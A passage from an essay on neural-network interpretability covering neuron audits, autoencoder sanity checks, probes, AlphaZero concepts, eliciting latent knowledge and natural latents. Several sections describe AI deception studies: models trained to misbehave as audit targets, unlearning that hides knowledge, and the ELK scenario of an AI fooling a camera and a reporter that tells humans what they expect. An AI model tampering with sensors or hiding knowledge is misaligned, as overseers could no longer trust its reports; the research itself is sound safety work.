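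Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape, which both a cat's face and the front of a car can have. It also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he clarified in a revision of 30 October that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Another neuron, in a large language model, was mostly active on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The decoded addresses and the translated Bengali both contained words with "pr".

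He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns during training that are related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

His main figures come from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two poles separately. About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and he could not yet explain 2 to 4 per cent. He warns that the numbers depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is considered a single thing.

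In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that the step from 1.7 to 90 per cent compares different models, since the earlier project studied the older GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. When Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, he judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. GPT-2 XL had not changed, so the whole increase came from better tools and a different standard for what counts as understood, but these figures don't show how much each contributed.

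The researchers who first studied InceptionV1 could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with newer improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Since he had changed the network, at least some of the earlier mixing came from the network itself. He thinks faults in the old design overloaded the later layers, and weak tools then made them look worse.

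Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with measurements on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero whenever the model ran, and its average prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its rare strong activations. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is lenient because random passages rarely concern a neuron's subject, which for one neuron was Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the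 damage that any simulation could have repaired. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, took a different approach at Anthropic. Earlier work had mostly described what activates a neuron, whereas they looked at what it contributes. A neuron with activation a adds

a × w

to the running total that passes from layer to layer, where w is a list of numbers that stays the same for every input. Shone and Dunlap translated these contributions into words with the J-lens, a technique from the Transformer Circuits Thread, a research journal that Anthropic publishes online. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two have little to do with each other, but the neuron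 does the same thing in both, which is to add "John". In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

This finding is easy to confuse with Cammarata's, but it is narrower. A neuron that always adds "John" does one job on the output side even if its inputs have nothing else in common. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons were generally related to the fact.

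Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons need no more parts than circuits made of autoencoder features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

Nanda is not persuaded that much has changed. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. He also worries about completeness, since a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with a neuron for socks. The first objection matters more for the question of distortion, because people with enough ingenuity can find something in common in almost any set of pictures. A description is therefore weak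 evidence until it predicts new cases. The V-shape description does fairly well on this test, because it implies that a dobermann's face should not activate the neuron, and it doesn't. The audits need to report such predictions for ordinary neurons as well as the famous ones.

Other evidence suggests that some meaningful features are spread across several neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used autoencoders on that network's early layers and found curve detectors that no single neuron showed, which filled gaps in a known set. The autoencoders also split some mixed neurons into cleaner parts. Cammarata's explanation for mixed neurons in InceptionV1 concerns its late layers, so it does not cover these cases. In a study of older image networks, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), participants found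 dictionary items easier to understand than neurons, especially in deep layers. That pattern fits his account of overloaded late layers.

Understandable neurons would not refute superposition either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that researchers observe polysemanticity, and that superposition is only one possible cause of it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all, and each neuron adds its own w to a running total of only 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another there, so the contributions of different neurons must overlap, however understandable each neuron is. The taxi network confused one Manhattan intersection with another because of this kind of overlap.

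Some of the apparent mixing thus came from researchers' methods, as results from GPT-2 XL suggest, and some came from poorly designed networks. How much mixing remains in current models depends on whether one examines their neurons or the total that the neurons contribute to.

### Checking the tools

Unlike Locke, an interpretability researcher has the entire network in front of her, and she can read every weight, rerun the network on any input and alter any part. So she can check a tool's output against the network's behaviour, as Bushnaq did with reconstructions and Tigges and colleagues did with simulated neurons. But this tests only the inputs she tries, and a tool that succeeds on average can still fail in the rare case that worries her.

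A model's behaviour is not always a better guide to what it has learned, either. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about computer security. The models did worse on questions about it, but most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining individual neurons helped to show how.

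Researchers can also test a tool on cases where they already know the answer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did so with artificial activations built from a known list of features. The autoencoders accounted for 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 9 per cent of the features, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well even when almost all its units are wrong. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used a task that researchers already understood well in GPT-2, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Autoencoders found interpretable features for this task, but these controlled the model less well than features computed from the known answer. The autoencoders also tended to miss a relevant feature if another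 was even slightly stronger.

Researchers test interpretability tools for large language models by planting contents for the tools to find. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. This training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activation, but doesn't directly reward true ones, so in principle the descriptions could become a private code between the two copies. The researchers therefore tested the tool on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. AI agents that used the descriptions were better at finding what was wrong with it than agents with other tools, and sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data. Shone and Dunlap likewise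 report that neurons helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had planted in models.

These tests resemble the surveyor's chessboard, but her correction works because the same lens takes every picture, whereas interpretability researchers can't be sure that their tools behave the same way on test cases as on real networks. Artificial activations are usually sums of fixed directions, as autoencoders assume, so they can show that a tool fails when its assumptions hold but not how it performs when they don't. Researchers typically plant behaviours through brief extra training on one narrow theme. A model that learned to deceive people during ordinary training might store that tendency differently, so a tool that finds every planted case could still miss it.

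## How should a learned world-model be read when its concepts may not be ours?

Even a perfect interpretability tool would return only directions and numbers, and a person would still have to decide what they mean. This is easy when a direction tracks something people already have a word for. When a direction only roughly matches a human concept, the network may be mistaken, it may divide the world in a different but sound way, or the tool may have produced the mismatch.

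### One probe, three readings

Suppose a researcher trains a probe, like Gurnee and Tegmark's, to read the positions of cities from a language model's activations. The probe is usually right to within 200 kilometres, but it puts Lisbon and Porto about 1,500 kilometres out in the Atlantic, towards Brazil.

The model may have the wrong positions for these cities, as the robot has the wrong plan of the mirrored room. Or it may arrange places partly by language, trade and migration, because this helps it predict text, and in those respects Lisbon is close to São Paulo. The error may also come from the probe. If most of the Portuguese-speaking cities in the probe's training set were Brazilian, it may have learned to treat any sign of Portuguese as evidence that a city is in South America.

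An interpreter who holds the filter view expects internal states to distort the world, so she will start by suspecting a mistake and trying to measure and correct it. To be consistent, she should suspect her probe too. An interpreter who holds the only-access view should find out what the model uses an arrangement of internal states for before she calls it wrong. A direct realist would treat the state much like a colleague's remark about Lisbon, working out what it is about and then checking it against the city. The three interpreters start differently but need the same tests.

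To find out whether the model or the probe made the mistake, she can train a second probe on a list with many more Portuguese towns, leaving out Lisbon and Porto. If the new probe places both cities on the coast, the activations probably contained the right positions all along. But the new probe might only have learned to put anything Portuguese in Portugal, so she should also ask the model how far Lisbon is from Madrid. A model that had misplaced Lisbon would tend to overestimate the distance, unless it had memorised the answer.

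If a probe reads the wrong position for Lisbon from a model's activations, the model may be mistaken about where Lisbon is, or the activations may represent something other than position. To find out which, a researcher has to change the activations. She can shift them until the probe reports the true position and see which of the model's answers change. If its estimates of distances and time zones improve, the model was using the activations as a position, and the position was wrong. If those estimates stay the same but the model now connects Lisbon less often with Brazilian music, the activations represented cultural ties.

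She can check whether the arrangement comes from the model or the probe by comparing the cities' activations directly. If São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro are among Lisbon's nearest neighbours, the model itself groups them with Lisbon. If the nearest neighbours are Porto and Madrid, the probe probably created the connection.

More than one reading can be true at once. A model might use cultural ties as a stand-in for position, and the arrangement would then be the model's own but still give wrong distances.

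These tests also work only for alternatives that the interpreter has thought of. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses a method that matches the image regions that activate a neuron with a fixed list of concepts. By this method, one network had learned the concept "airplane" while training to recognise scenes such as hangars. Räz objects that the right concept may not be on the list, and that the same regions fit several descriptions. The network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars rather than a plane. Artificial pictures of a matt wooden plane and a chrome pipe would help separate these two descriptions, but no finite set of pictures rules out every other description.

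### Concepts without a word

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines have different concepts, and propose inventing words for the machines' concepts. For example, they would rename the neuron that tracks whether a review is favourable by adding a subscript M (for "machine") to "sentiment". The subscript is a reminder that the neuron probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet.

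Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent them. One word made the model keep to a requested length. Another stood for the model's own standard of a good answer, and using it in prompts showed what kind of answer the model rates highly.

Some researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply that adversarial examples will probably persist and that superhuman systems will widen the gap. Superhuman systems may not widen it, however, because a system can outperform people by calculating faster with familiar concepts. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that a new word only labels a concept. Someone still has to learn what the word means.

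### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could nevertheless read many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

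AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers took a continuation it preferred and a worse one it had considered, and recorded the network's activations at each step t, writing z⁺ for the first and z⁻ for the second. They then looked for a direction v with

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step,

choosing the v whose entries had the smallest total size, so that most of them would be zero. Such a direction may represent something that the preferred plan increases. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

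They kept a direction only if it passed two further tests. First, studying positions that exemplified the direction had to help another network learn to play such positions, whereas studying examples chosen with a random direction did not. Second, the direction had to carry information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

In one resulting puzzle, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to move its forces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues found it hard to name the concept without oversimplifying it, so they taught it through examples.

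Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted puzzles before and after studying AlphaZero's solutions to other puzzles. Afterwards they were better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments suggested they understood its plans.

The study had only four players and no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this type of puzzle. The concepts were also partly familiar. According to Schut and colleagues, they often combine known ideas in ways that break with traditional principles, perhaps because people have fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions. And because the researchers had discarded any concept that another network couldn't learn from examples, the study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Still, it shows that a machine's concepts can differ from ours without being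 wrong, and that people can sometimes benefit from learning them.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A grandmaster who doubts one of AlphaZero's plans can play it out and see who wins. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider what happens when people can't check the answer. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos they would rate best.

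Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or interfere with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a theft. The video would look fine. But to predict it correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the interference, so its internal state probably contains the fact missing from the video.

The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's state z. People can supply correct answers for simple cases, and the hope is that the reporter will go on to answer hard cases correctly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside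 the vault. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. If v(z) stands for the actions and the video, then

direct translator: answer = T(z)
human simulator: answer = B(v(z)).

In every training case that people understand fully, the translator's answer, T(z), is the same as the simulator's, B(v(z)). Both reporters therefore have the same error, and training gives no reason to prefer the translator. If people mislabel some cases, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. The two differ only when someone has fooled the camera, and then the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

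A probe trained on human labels has the same weakness, because it may track only what people believe.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that the predictor's concepts and people's both reflect one underlying reality, so that some translation between them exists. But a search for any mapping between them may find the simulator first. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposed remedy, which was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, because a simulator ignores everything in that state that doesn't affect what people see. But a reporter could pass this test without being any more accurate, by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that fit the video.

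Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, and hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. Others have aimed for methods that usually work. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* mentions Collin Burns's argument that finding concepts without human labels should still work on superhuman systems, because it doesn't depend on people getting the answers right.

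*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) proposes training a language model under many qualities of oversight and telling it which one applies. When the model is in use, people would ask for the answer that suits an ideal evaluator. This might work because models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and researchers have used probes to find directions related to truth without human labels. But no one can train a model with an ideal evaluator, so the method relies on the model extending a pattern beyond anything people have checked. A model that had instead learned to simulate increasingly careful humans would also fit the training data.

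### When is translation possible?

A direct translator can exist only if the predictor's state determines the values of the human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this is guaranteed. They consider two modellers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

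- **Mediation**: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ give no further information about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy**: either observation alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

One example is a gas at a steady temperature. Measuring any one region gives the temperature of all the others. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region give practically no further information about those in a distant one.

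The theorem assumes that both modellers' hidden variables satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's variables, whatever his are, if and only if Λ also satisfies redundancy. If each observation alone determines Λ, then Λ is something the observations have in common. Bob's variables account for everything the observations have in common, so they must determine Λ. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. Λ is a function of his variable in both cases only if each observation alone determines Λ.

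In the example of the robot's door, the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are single sensor readings, each right nine times in ten. The state of the door satisfies mediation, because the errors are independent, but not redundancy, because one reading leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the door. If Bob's only hidden variable is the first reading, nobody can reliably translate it into "open" or "shut".

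Now let X₁ and X₂ each be a batch of nine readings. One batch leaves only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the door. When mediation is exact, Wentworth and Lorell's bound is twice this figure, so any variables Bob might use leave less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the door.

The theorem also suggests a way around the lamp problem, in which a program could replace the lamp's height and brightness with mixtures of the two. Suppose the pictures come in pairs, with the lamp at the same height in both but its brightness changed at random. The height can be worked out from either picture, and nothing else connects the two. Any variables that explain the connection must then determine the height, even if they also contain other information.

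Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents don't always exist, and the mathematics doesn't show that they exist for most of the world. Wentworth's broader natural abstraction hypothesis is that they do exist for most of the physical world, and that very different minds will therefore arrive at much the same concepts. In support of convergence, Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that researchers find recognisable concepts in networks. But babies all have human brains, and most of these networks learned from human data, so this evidence faces the same objections as the convergence of networks in general.

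Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and finding it could still be very hard. In the vault, the guarantee may also fail just when people need it. Normally a camera and a weight sensor would each be enough to establish that the diamond is there. Once a thief has fooled the camera, the two disagree, and the diamond's presence no longer satisfies redundancy.

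### From concepts to claims

Translating a network's concepts doesn't show which claims about the world it represents, because a concept such as "Lisbon" can't be true or false in the way that "Lisbon is near the Azores" can. Chalmers (2025) therefore argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should look for propositions, which are true or false, and for a system's attitudes to them, such as belief and desire. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Attitudes matter too, because a network could represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about. Chalmers's long-term goal is thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

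His simplest example is a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. An engineer who found both numbers inside could tell them apart by warming the room, because only the represented temperature would change. This is much harder in a language model, because its goals, if it has any, may change with every prompt.

Chalmers counts a mouse's map of its surroundings as a kind of claim, and doesn't require a network to contain anything like sentences. He also accepts that researchers may have to refine or replace ordinary categories such as belief. Patricia and Paul Churchland have long criticised these categories as crude even for describing people.

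Chalmers cites the probes of Othello-GPT as evidence that the network represents propositions about the board. In the draft paper *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Tsvetkov objects that having information about a proposition is not the same as representing it. Tsvetkov says the network might represent the square E4 and the colour black separately, and the probe, not the network, might combine them.

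This is a good objection to evidence from probes alone. It is less convincing for Othello-GPT, because when researchers changed the state of a single square, the network's moves changed to suit the new board. The later layers must therefore connect the colour with the right square without the probe. Few studies of language models have evidence this specific.

Tsvetkov also worries that there will be too many propositions. A network that represents E4 as black also carries the information that E4 is not white and that either E4 or E5 is black, and a researcher could train a probe for each. A useful log would have to omit most of these propositions, and a natural rule is to keep only the ones that affect what the network does.

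### Learning about nature from networks

Scientists increasingly use neural networks to study nature, and a scientific model can be useful even though it distorts what it represents. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) describes a model of liquid flow in which everything happens on a flat grid and time advances in steps. No real liquid is like this, but physicists have used the model to explain large-scale patterns of flow. They would be mistaken only if they took the grid to show what liquids are made of.

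Duede argues that deep networks are idealised models of the same kind. Their inputs and outputs stand for measured quantities, but we have no good reason to believe the individual units and weights between them stand for particular parts of nature. That conclusion now needs exceptions, such as the taxi network's directions for individual intersections.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan has defended a similar comparison with highly simplified toy models. Such models need not resemble what they represent, because the way scientists interpret them supports conclusions about the world. Kieval replies in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that this interpretation is missing when scientists apply a standard network to their data. Users of a toy model decide which part stands for what and reason from those parts to the real system, whereas users of a standard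 network usually just read off its prediction. Kieval thinks that if this also counted as representation, the word would mean very little.

Kieval argues that probes and interventions may not supply the missing interpretation, because they mainly explain the network, and explaining the network does not necessarily explain what it models. The chess study is a counterexample, since the grandmasters learned something about chess and not just about AlphaZero. The evidence from networks trained on planetary orbits is more mixed. The networks represented real features of an orbit, but the researchers recognised these features because they already knew Kepler's and Newton's laws and could look for them.

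Kieval proposes a middle course, in which a network can represent nature if scientists build their knowledge of the subject into its design. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example. Its design pushes its estimates of the distances between a protein's building blocks to obey the triangle inequality,

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C),

as the distances between any three points in space must. This gives scientists some reason to trust what the network has learned, even where they can't interpret it.

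AlphaFold2's use of the triangle inequality is only a modest reason to trust its predictions, because countless wrong shapes also satisfy the inequality. Most of the evidence for AlphaFold2 still comes from comparing its predictions with measured protein structures. A built-in assumption also helps only if it is true. The triangle inequality is safe, but a network designed around a mistaken theory could be unable to represent the facts that would refute it.
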